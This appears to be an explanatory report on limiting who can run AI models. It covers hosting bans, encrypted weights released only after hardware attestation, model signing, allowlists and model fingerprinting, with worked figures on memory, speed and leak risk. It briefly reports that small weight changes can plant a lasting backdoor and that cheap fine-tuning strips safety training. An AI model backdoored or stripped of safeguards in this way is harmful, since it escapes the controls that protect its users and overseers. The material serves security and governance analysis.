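# Permissioned runtimes and hosting bans as ways to restrict access to AI models

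## Where access to an AI model can be cut off

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The weights and the model's architecture (the plan of the calculations that use them) are enough to run the model. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Companies and governments have proposed two kinds of measure to limit who can do this once a model exists. A permissioned runtime is an execution environment that runs a model only after a check confirms that the environment, the user or the model is approved. A hosting prohibition is a rule, order or policy that stops cloud providers or model hubs from hosting a given model or serving certain customers. Cloud providers rent out computers or serve models on them over the internet, while model hubs are sites, such as Hugging Face, that store weights for download.

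How far either measure reaches depends on where the weights are. Users of a hosted model send requests to a service and never receive the weights, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, notes that customers reach a closed model through a paid API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), while an open-weight model runs on the user's own equipment. A model can be both hosted and open-weight if its developer sells access to it and also gives away the weights.

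*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why the difference matters for control. Weights are both information that people can copy and share and a tool that does useful work on the right computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, but cannot take the information back once it is out. Withholding part of it doesn't help either. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the final code for generating text, but users could find substitutes online.

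### From the developer to the user

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, passed through most of the points where access to a model can be cut off in autumn 2026. Moonshot AI opened it to paying customers through its API on 23 October and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Control over access is tightest at the developer's own service. Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI sorted uses into allowed, forbidden and case-by-case, monitored customers, and could block them or change the rules later. A developer can also give customers different levels of access or cap the number of queries. A government that wants a hosted model withheld can start with its developer, as with the June 2026 order to Anthropic,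 the company behind the Claude models. Users can still train another model on a hosted model's outputs, which is called distillation. A cap on queries slows this but doesn't rule it out.

If the developer publishes the weights, the next place to cut off access is the model hub. Hugging Face wrote in its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments*, submitted to that US Commerce Department agency (NTIA), that a hub can attach a warning to a troublesome model, gate the files so that only people with permission can download them, or remove them. These measures do not affect copies that people already hold or share privately. Some developers skip hubs, as xAI did when it released its Grok model through a torrent, a file-sharing method in which downloaders supply each other.

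After a model is published, any remaining safeguards are those its developer built into it. For this reason, Moonshot AI kept cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training. Metro Libre reported that the released version solved 81% of the problems on one test of hacking skill, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The reduction is modest, and the figures are Moonshot's own. Shevlane pointed out that a user who has the weights can retrain a model to learn what its developer left out.

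Some cloud providers serve a model themselves, while others, or other departments of the same ones, rent out bare machines on which customers load what they like. A company that serves a model knows which one it is serving and can drop it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) listed seven platforms that offered the new model through an API on the day of release, and four places to download the weights, of which three belonged to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argued that providers that rent out machines could secure infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules, up to refusing a customer or declining to deploy an unlicensed model. They thought that billing records and basic hardware data would probably let a provider tell large-scale training from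 inference. A provider can't see finer properties, such as the kind of training data, without access to the customer's code and data, and the same seems true of which model a customer has loaded.

Developers can still bind hosts by contract after they publish a model. Under the K3.1 Pro licence, a firm that offers the model to others as a service and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

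Access can also be controlled at the chip. Shevlane described research in which a model performs well only when it receives a secret key, which the developer stores on trusted hardware. Copied weights are of little use without the key. This protects only weights that were locked before they left the developer, so it cannot restrict access to weights already published unlocked.

The last place where access can be cut off is the user's own machine. A developer can ship software with a licence key that expires, but Shevlane judged such methods less secure than their cloud equivalents, and the developer cannot directly monitor what the user does. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts this lack of oversight as both the benefit and the risk of local hosting, because all users, including malicious ones, gain privacy, an unchanging version of the model and the freedom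 to modify it.

| Point | Who controls it | What they can refuse | What is out of their reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Accounts, kinds of use, volume of queries, the whole model | Published weights; models that others distilled from its outputs |
| Model hub | The company that runs the hub | Storage of a model; downloads without permission | Existing copies, torrents, private transfers |
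| Cloud provider | The company that serves the model or rents out the machine | A customer; a model in its own catalogue | Most of what customers load on rented machines; machines it does not own |
| Chip | The chip maker, with whoever holds the key | The unlocking of encrypted weights | Weights published in the clear |
| User's machine | The user | Updates, checks and monitoring | Models too large for the machine |

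### Which models need a rented server

The bottom right cell of the table decides how much a hosting prohibition can achieve, and simple arithmetic fills it in. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights generally have to sit in memory, and the space they take is

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A parameter is a single weight, which developers commonly store in 16 bits (2 bytes). Engineers can compress the weights by rounding them to 8 bits (1 byte) or 4 bits (half a byte). This is called quantisation, and it may cause some loss of quality. Inference also needs working space, which Solaiman and colleagues estimate adds around 20%.

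| Model | Parameters | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs 4 GB of memory (8 billion × 0.5 bytes), or a little under 5 GB with working space, which an ordinary laptop has. Solaiman and colleagues gave the example of a model of this size, distilled from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, that runs on a personal computer. Because no cloud provider is involved, rules addressed to cloud providers don't affect its use.

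K3.1 Pro at 4 bits needs 2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes, or 1.4 TB, before any working space. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, makes the same calculation and concludes that consumer graphics cards in a single machine have practically no chance of running it. This calculation slightly understates the real load. K3, its predecessor with the same number of parameters, shipped in a mixture of 4-bit and 16-bit formats that takes about 1.56 TB, according to a user's post on Hugging Face, *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, another user ran K3 on sixteen of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips and recorded 102.75 GB of weights on each, or roughly 1.64 TB in all.

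A model also needs more memory to process longer text. Solaiman and colleagues calculated how much for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its weights take up 810 GB at 16 bits, which fits on eleven Nvidia H100 chips of 80 GB each. At the longest text the model accepts, stored intermediate results add 123 GB, so the model needs a twelfth chip.

Muse Spark Open falls in between, and it shows that the boundary between models that run at home and models that need a data centre is not fixed. Meta says that two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each can hold the entire model. This is possible if the weights take 8 bits or fewer. At 8 bits, the model needs 816 GB plus a fifth, or about 980 GB, which is just under the two machines' combined terabyte. Weights stored at 16 bits would not fit. A desktop is fast enough because only 42 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token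 (a word or fragment of a word), so the computer holds everything in memory but reads only a small part at each step. The hardware is still expensive. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) priced an alternative set-up, four machines with 256 GB each, at roughly $38,000.

So a hosting prohibition would have the most effect on the largest open-weight models, where it would affect most users. Developers are publishing more of these models. Muse Spark Open appeared on 15 October 2026, and the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 two weeks later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). K3.1 Pro followed within a week. But even models this large can run on a server the user owns. The copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card in Dell's catalogue names a Dell server that can run the model, and a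 company or government that buys such machines has no host who could refuse it.

A model's size is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. Models well below 10 billion parameters fit on home computers, and NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of the agency's 2024 report on open weights, noted that people use such models to make sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images.

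### Where the ideas came from

Permissioned runtimes descend most directly from structured access, Shevlane's name for a practice he saw emerging at OpenAI and Google. Until then, AI researchers had mostly debated which models, code and findings to publish and which to keep back. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released the smaller versions of GPT-2 first. Shevlane asked instead how to arrange the interaction between user and model so that the user can neither misuse the model nor get around the limits by altering or rebuilding it. He thought the cloud suited this far better than software on the user's own hardware, which he called "an uphill struggle". He also suggested a shared platform that would host models from many developers and control who may use which capabilities, without giving away the models' weights. This would help the many academic laboratories that cannot afford to run such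 a service themselves.

Two years later NTIA set out the US government's options for models whose weights are widely available. The government could restrict them by prohibiting wide distribution of certain models' weights, controlling the weights' export, licensing the firms that receive them, or limiting access through APIs. It could also mandate a staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step while studying what goes wrong, or have an agency approve a model's licence terms before publication. A second option was to monitor models, building up the staff and tests to spot dangerous ones and act when one appeared. The third was to accept openness or actively promote it, for example with subsidies.

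NTIA saw drawbacks to each option. Restriction might keep dangerous capabilities from hostile states and criminals, but it would slow safety research, could push talent and investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing models. Monitoring would cost the government a lot and burden smaller companies. Under a hands-off policy, the government would understand the risks less well and have fewer ways to respond. The largest model in the table above is Chinese, which supports the objection about other countries.

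None of the restrictions NTIA listed targeted the companies that rent out computers. The idea of targeting them came from work on computing power as a point of regulation, such as the paper by Heim and colleagues, which compared cloud providers with airlines that must check passengers' identities and deny boarding in certain cases.

### Environment, model, customer

Arguments about these measures often run together three questions that need separate answers.

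Checking whether the environment is approved mainly matters to a developer who wants to let a model run outside its own data centre without losing the weights. For example, if a bank wants to run a closed model on its own servers, the developer can send the weights encrypted and release the key only after remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. A successful check gives the developer some assurance that nobody is copying the weights, but it doesn't show what the bank's staff will ask the model to do.

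The owner of a machine, a host or a government can restrict access by keeping a list of approved or banned models. Whoever applies the list must be able to recognise a model. This is easy for a host with a catalogue, much harder on a rented machine, and harder still for derivative models, which people make by fine-tuning, merging or compressing an existing one.

A provider can cut off access by refusing customers it has not approved. Know-your-customer rules require it to verify a customer's identity before serving them. An approved customer may still load a forbidden model, and a customer who fails the check may be able to run a model on their own computer.

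A permissioned runtime can restrict access by model, customer or environment, depending on its design. A hosting prohibition restricts the model, the customer or both. Heim and colleagues, for instance, listed refusing an unlicensed model and refusing an unlicensed developer as examples of enforcement, though a provider needs different information for each. The environment in which K3.1 Pro runs can no longer be restricted, because anyone can download the weights. A government that wanted to limit its use would have to target the model and the customer, and could do so only at hosts within its reach.

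## Encrypted weights that open only in approved environments

A developer that sends a model's weights to a customer can forbid copying in the contract, but can't physically prevent it. Ordinary encryption protects the weights only in transit or on disk. Inference consists of operations such as matrix multiplication, which need direct access to the weights, inputs and outputs, as Anthropic explained in its *Confidential Inference Paper*. The computer therefore has to decrypt the weights before using them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, listed who might then read them on a normal server: the host operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, another customer on the same machine, or someone with physical access.

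A trusted execution environment is meant to close this gap in hardware. Intel's version, TDX, encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, several of which can share one physical machine) with keys that the operator's software never holds. It also detects tampering with that memory. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, have a matching confidential mode. The GPU starts in a protected state, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the GPU and the main processor (CPU), and between GPUs that share a model. The third element, remote attestation, provides a signature that a distant party can trace to the chip's manufacturer.

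Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a lack of trust among three parties. The model's owner worries that the operator of the machines will copy the weights. The operator worries that the model owner's software will attack its machines, and the data's owner worries that either of them will read the data. When a model runs on a customer's premises, the customer is usually both operator and data owner, so the model's owner is handing the weights to someone who controls the building, the network and the administrator's password.

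### From locked file to running model

Nvidia set out the procedure for a proprietary model on a customer's machines in *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. With some steps merged, it runs as follows:

1. The developer builds and signs the software that will serve the model, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy that states when the key may be released. It places the key and the policy with a key-management service.
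2. The customer's operator configures the firmware and the host system, turns on the GPU's confidential mode, and starts the developer's software in a protected virtual machine.
3. A verifier sends that virtual machine a fresh random number, or nonce, which serves as a challenge and works only once.
4. Software in the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU, including a measurement of the software now running. All of it is tied to the nonce.
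5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and a GPU in an unapproved state.
6. A key broker confirms who is asking and how the verification came out, then sends the key over a secure channel. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to answer requests.

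A measurement is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the software, and changing the software changes the fingerprint. The core of the evidence can be written as

E = Sign(m, c, t),

where m is the measurement, c the challenge and t a temporary public key that the workload has just created. The signing key belongs to the hardware.

Each part prevents a different attack. Without m, any program on a genuine chip could collect the key. Without c, someone could record a successful answer and reuse it later. Without t, an impostor could pass on another machine's valid evidence and receive the key. The broker encrypts the model key to t, so only the workload that produced the evidence can decrypt it.

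The developer's control also depends on who runs the key service. In Nvidia's procedure, the service is on the customer's premises. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on Kubernetes (software that manages programs across many machines), involves the owner of the secret more directly. In one of its two modes, the owner runs a service that holds the key and can refuse each release. An intermediary first checks the evidence, then forwards the request with the workload's public key. The other mode is for cloud key services that can't encrypt a key to an outside party's public key. The intermediary proves its own state to the owner's key service and receives the key in readable form. This mode is easier to use with existing cloud products, but the owner has to trust one more program.

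### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of control. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* described the package as a developer-preview specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite. OPAQUE is aiming the standard at companies that fine-tune open models on their own data and at AI laboratories whose customers insist on running a closed model on infrastructure they control.

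The manifest is a document that travels with the encrypted weights. It identifies them and contains a policy listing the approved measurements and the hardware evidence a machine must supply. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign the policy. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explained the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A publisher's signature on a model shows which file the publisher signed. The manifest's policy is used to decide separately whether a particular machine may unlock that file now.

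Siddique also ran the public example, which creates a manifest, signs it with the builder's and the custodian's keys, and registers that exact manifest with the broker. A request that reported the approved measurement received the key. A second request, which represented a modified version of the serving software, received a fresh challenge but no key because its measurement was not on the accepted list. The manifest that the broker applies has to be registered in advance because anyone can write one that approves their own software and sign it with their own keys.

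The test suite contains 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. Siddique listed their subjects as manifest signatures, the conditions for releasing a key, the runtime's custody of the key, and derivative lineage, which records which model another was made from. If the levels follow that order, more than three-quarters of the cases concern signatures and key release, and only ten concern derivative models.

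All 91 cases pass, but this shows only that the code's logic behaves as the specification requires. The tests use made-up certificates instead of the chip makers' real ones and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. The demonstration that visitors can try is even further from a real deployment. It runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key, and never starts a hardware enclave or loads a model. Siddique called the suite a self-test, not independent certification.

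OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on real hardware, using an Nvidia H100 GPU and separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of the software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. This helps people check that the published program comes from the published source code, but doesn't show whether the hardware protects the weights. A builder who wants assurance about a particular machine has to run the hardware test on it.

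#### Taking access back

A developer may want to end a customer's access after releasing the key, so the manifest requires the protected software to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. A shorter interval lets the developer cut off access sooner but makes the service more vulnerable to outages. With a 24-hour interval, a customer whose permission the developer withdraws just after a renewal can use the model for almost another day, while a customer in good standing loses the model if the key service is down for more than a day.

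The specification cannot enforce this by itself. Siddique noted that deployment teams must connect renewal to the program that serves the model and supply a suitable clock. He added that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has been erased from a real machine's memory.

In March, the AI infrastructure company Corvex (2026) announced early availability of a product similar to OPAQUE's. It too releases the key only after attestation, and it protects the key transfer with encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Corvex says that its customers' weights are readable only inside the GPU's protected memory and never appear in the server's main memory. This would be stricter than Nvidia's general procedure, which lets the software read the weights inside the protected virtual machine. However, the claim comes from marketing material and was published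 without test results.

### Gemini on customers' own servers

Google offers the clearest large-scale example of a closed model running on customers' premises. In April, Shirodkar (2025) announced in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that Google would bring its Gemini models to Google Distributed Cloud, a managed system that runs in the customer's own data centre, with a public preview planned for the third quarter. Customers could buy the hardware, Nvidia B200 systems, from Google or from suppliers such as Dell. Dell has since written in *A Partnership Made for Data Control* that organisations can now run Gemini locally.

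The demand came from organisations that must keep data on their premises because of regulation, sovereignty, network delay or the volume of data. Shirodkar wrote that their only options had been open-source models and tools, which they often had to assemble themselves. A protected runtime therefore gives developers of closed models a way to win customers who would otherwise download open weights.

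The hardware in this deployment protects both the customer's data and the model. Dell says that both stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. According to IT-Online, customers are assured that nobody else can view or modify their prompts and fine-tuning data, and Nvidia's technology also protects sensitive code in the Gemini models from unauthorised access. Nvidia says the combination of speed and confidential computing made the product possible.

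Shirodkar did not explain how Google releases the keys, so it is unclear how closely the system resembles the Weight Custody Manifest. The question matters most for the version that has no connection to outside networks, which Google says the US government has authorised for Secret and Top Secret work. That version can't contact a Google server for permission every day, so either the key service sits inside the isolated site or the permission lasts a long time. In both cases the developer would have to set the conditions for ending access in advance, because it could not revoke access over the network.

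### The cost in speed

Few customers would pay for protection that halved a model's speed. Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost zero to more than a third, and most of the variation comes from software.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, tested the same kind of GPU that Google uses, the B200, with Intel's protected virtual machines. They ran each workload with protection on and off on the same physical machine. Protection reduced the number of tokens produced per second by about 1–3% with well-tuned software, and often by 30–40% with standard software.

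They traced much of the difference to the instructions that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each one takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 with protection on, because the channel that carries it is now encrypted. The added time per generation step is therefore roughly

extra time = instructions per step × 12 microseconds.

One widely used serving program, vLLM, sends about 185 instructions per step, which was predicted to add 2.2 milliseconds. In the test, a step went from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28, and output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Most of the slowdown disappears if the software bundles the instructions so that the GPU can replay them as one. In a synthetic test that imitated a model, bundling cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Another serving program, SGLang, had a second kind of slowdown because protection forced the GPU to wait each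 time the CPU read back a token. Software patches removed nearly all of that delay.

Models too large for one GPU lose some performance that patches can't restore, because the hardware encrypts all data sent between GPUs. For MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, the performance loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight when answers were 2,048 tokens long. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs reached 14%, because the traffic needed to process the prompt made up a larger share of the work.

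Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, tested an older chip, a single H100 rented from Google Cloud, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Protection lengthened the wait for the first token by 21.8% on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and by 27.8% on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to the unprotected run, the baseline used in the other studies. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them as a share of the slower, protected run. Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found throughput losses of only 4–8% on the H100, so the older chip can't fully explain the Mozilla result.

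| Study | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
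| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Chrapek | H100 | Several workloads | 4–8% |

Wang and colleagues did not profile their system, so they couldn't say which parts of it caused the slowdown. They advised operators to set aside 15–25% more capacity as a starting point. Their larger model also reached its limit sooner under protection, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Chrapek found that the performance loss shrinks as a system handles more requests at once and longer inputs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests on Nvidia's H200. In those tests, the attestation software added no measurable overhead to inference.

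Protection slows startup. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved from the CPU to the GPU at 3.5 GB a second with protection on and 51.6 GB a second without it, so filling one GPU with 100 GB of weights would take 29 seconds instead of 2. This delay happens only when the model loads, so it matters little for a server that then runs for weeks. Asad and Grunseid did not time the attestation.

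None of these figures comes from Google's own deployment, but they suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason to refuse a protected runtime if someone tunes the software. Under a scheme like the Weight Custody Manifest, the developer has to do most of this tuning, because the customer cannot install a faster version unless its measurement is on the approved list.

### Who has to cooperate

A protected runtime needs several organisations to keep doing their part, whereas an ordinary download needs a willing publisher and a big enough computer. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the duties between these organisations, and the table below combines that division with the steps described above.

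| Party | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Developer | Build and sign the serving software, encrypt the weights, set the release policy, approve each new version |
| Chip makers | Build signing keys into the hardware, publish the certificates behind them, revoke those that are no longer safe |
| Operator of the machines | Buy supported hardware, turn on its protections, keep the firmware at approved versions |
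| Key-release authority | Keep the reference values, check the evidence, record each release |
| Customer | Accept software it may not be able to inspect, and agree what it may log and where it may send data |

If the operator leaves protection switched off or runs firmware nobody has approved, the server gets no key. Routine maintenance can also leave a server without a key. A security update to the serving software changes its measurement, so the model won't start unless the developer approves the new version before the customer installs it.

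Nvidia argues elsewhere in the same guide that the parties can agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and the key-release policy instead of giving each other unrestricted review of their source code. It says the customer may still want a source review or an outside audit when the stakes are high, especially if the developer's code handles the customer's data.

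A runtime that hides the customer's prompts from outsiders also hides them from the developer, unless the customer and developer agree otherwise, so by default the developer can't monitor users as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Hiding a tenant's work this way also matters for cloud providers.

### Leaks across many sites

Protected hardware reduces but doesn't eliminate the chance that a customer copies the weights. The approved software may itself leak them, since a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. Siddique warned that an attested program with an approved export function still has that function. The method also depends on the signing keys inside the chips remaining secret, because anyone who has a key can produce a valid signature. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and OPAQUE points to their work and doesn't claim to have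 solved the problem.

A small risk at each site becomes a large one across many sites. Let p be the chance that the weights leak from a given site within a year, and n the number of sites. If leaks at different sites are independent, the chance that no site leaks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 100 sites and p = 1%, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The 1% is illustrative, not measured.

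| Sites | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

If each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak over three years is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. To keep the yearly chance of a leak below 10% across all 100 sites, the developer would need to hold each site's yearly chance to about 0.1%, or roughly one leak per site in a thousand years.

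The independence assumption is questionable because every site runs the same serving software and probably the same type of chip, and a flaw in either could expose all of them together. For a given p, shared flaws make the 63% too high. In the extreme case, where either every site leaks or none does, the chance of at least one leak stays at 1%. This offers little reassurance, because dropping its weakest customers wouldn't protect the developer from a shared flaw, and p itself would be higher if one discovery opened every site.

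Sites also differ in how secure they are. If 99 sites each have an independent 0.1% chance of a leak, the chance that at least one leaks is about 9.4%. Adding one careless site with a 20% chance raises it to 27.5%. A developer that offers weights to many customers therefore has good reason to be selective about the last few it adds.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved in keeping p low. It proposes 262 security controls against 31 highly feasible lines of attack, with organised criminals and insiders in mind, and estimates that an organisation could put them in place within six to twelve months. An AI laboratory can do this once for its own data centre, but if 100 customers host the model, someone has to consider the same threats at 100 sites, even if encryption and attestation deal with some of them.

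One leak does the same harm no matter how many other sites remain secure. A readable copy of the weights works without a key, so withdrawing the key from every customer would cut off those customers but leave the copy usable.

### Weights already in the clear

For the same reason, the method can't restrict access to models whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI could encrypt the file today, but anyone who wanted the model would use an unencrypted copy.

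A joint paper by Microsoft and Nvidia for companies that run open-weight models concludes that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Whoever deploys the model therefore has to supply controls that a hosted model's provider would normally supply. Deployers also have to guard against tampering, since the security firm Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research arm showed that small changes to a model can plant a lasting backdoor.

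Cryptography can still help users verify published weights. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a signature confirming that the file they received is the one its developer published. This check protects users from tampered models but does not restrict what they do with genuine ones. The Weight Custody Manifest can optionally link to a standard for such signatures, so a single manifest can cover both the origin of a file and the conditions for unlocking it.

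A company that fine-tunes a published model can encrypt the resulting weights and release the key only to approved servers. A hospital that fine-tuned K3.1 Pro on its patient records, for example, could do this to protect whatever the model had learned from them. Anyone else could still download the original model and fine-tune it on their own data.

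## Machines that run only approved models

Encryption restricts access only to models that their developers locked before release. An allowlist, or list of approved models, could also restrict access to models published without encryption. If a chip, operating system or cloud service enforced an allowlist, it would not run Kimi K3.1 Pro until someone approved the model. This requires a reliable way to identify a model, an organisation that keeps the list, and a check that the machine's owner can't switch off. Companies already have tools for identifying model files, but ordinary servers don't have such a check.

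### Signing a model file

To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of each file (a short string calculated from the file's contents) and signs the set of hashes with a private key. Before loading the model, a user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the signed ones and checks the signature. If either check fails, the files have been altered or come from someone other than the developer.

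Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced free software for signing models of any size and format. They work at Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) hosts the project. Developers can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, a public service that ties each signature to an account and records it in a log whose entries nobody can change. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore because the log prevents an attacker from giving one user a different version of the model than everyone else gets.

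OpenSSF points out that the team that puts a model into service is usually not the team that trained it, so companies have their own reasons to check signatures. HiddenLayer reports that Nvidia's NGC catalogue, from which companies download models, is adopting the signing standard, though HiddenLayer helps lead the project and has an interest in its success. Google also planned to build signing into uploads to model hubs. The software only checks whether a signature is valid, so a company that wants to keep out unsigned models has to add a rule that stops them loading. The company can enforce the rule because it owns the machines and can deny staff the administrator rights needed to remove it.

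A signature covers the stored file but not what happens once the model is running. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif wrote that no production system signs each output to link it to a particular model version. A customer of a hosted model therefore can't use the file's signature to confirm which model produced an output.

### Who keeps the list

Someone has to decide which models, or which developers, a machine will accept, because a signature alone is not an approval. If Moonshot AI signed K3.1 Pro, the signature would be as valid on a criminal's servers as on a hospital's.

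A company can allow only approved models on its own servers, and a cloud provider can serve only approved models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates access control by cloud providers, including refusal to deploy unlicensed models, as feasible today. But customers can move to a provider in another country or buy their own machines. An operating system could enforce a list of approved models on those machines, but an owner with administrator rights could disable the check or install another system. To bind unwilling owners, the chip itself would therefore have to enforce the list, and the chip maker or a government would have to control it.

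The amount of work also depends on how the list treats derivative models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, many of them altered versions of others. Reviewing two million models for one hour each would take about a thousand working years. The list's keeper could avoid this by approving a model together with all its derivatives, but this would also approve versions with their safeguards removed. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which training on ten examples, at a cost of under $0.20, undermined a model's safety training.

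The keeper can withdraw a model by deleting its entry, but each machine will go on accepting the model until it receives the new list. Sigstore's log can't be used to withdraw models this way because it keeps every signing on record. Refusing everything signed by the same developer would be quicker, but it would also block that developer's harmless models. The list can instead carry an expiry date, after which the machine loads nothing until it has a fresh copy. Choosing the date involves the same compromise as renewal under the Weight Custody Manifest. The machine also needs a clock its owner can't turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a reliable clock among the requirements for a chip that enforces rules with time limits.

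### Recognising a model from its contents

A hash is the simplest way to recognise a model, and it is very strict. SHA-256, a common hash function, reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes, or 32 weights if each takes 16 bits. It combines each block with the result of the previous one:

s_i = f(s_(i−1), b_i),

where b_i is the current block and s_i the result so far. The last result is the hash. Changing one weight changes the result for its block and therefore all the results after it, and the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that about half the bits of the final hash will differ. The chance that two different files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 2^256, which is small enough to ignore.

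Exact hash matching suits an allowlist, since a machine will refuse an approved model that someone has tampered with. It makes a list of banned models almost useless, because someone could change one of K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights by a tiny amount, and the model would behave as before but no longer match the banned hash. Enforcing a ban, or approving a whole family of models, requires a method that recognises models derived from a listed one.

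#### Comparing the insides of two models

A fingerprint is a set of measurements that should stay similar when someone modifies a model. Some methods use only the stored weights, so a machine could check a file before running it. For example, *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a feature from one set of weights in each layer. Other methods run the model on test inputs and record its internal activity.

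Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six methods of judging whether two models are related. They tested 56 models from seven families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. These formed 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated pairs. Each method counted two models as related if their similarity score was at least 0.5.

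| Method | What it compares | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, position by position | 8.3% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 6.1% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity at one layer | 0% | 100% |
| CREF | Responses to chosen concepts | 0% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | 0% | 71.4% |
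| TrFP (the authors' own) | Changes in activity from layer to layer | 0% | 0% |

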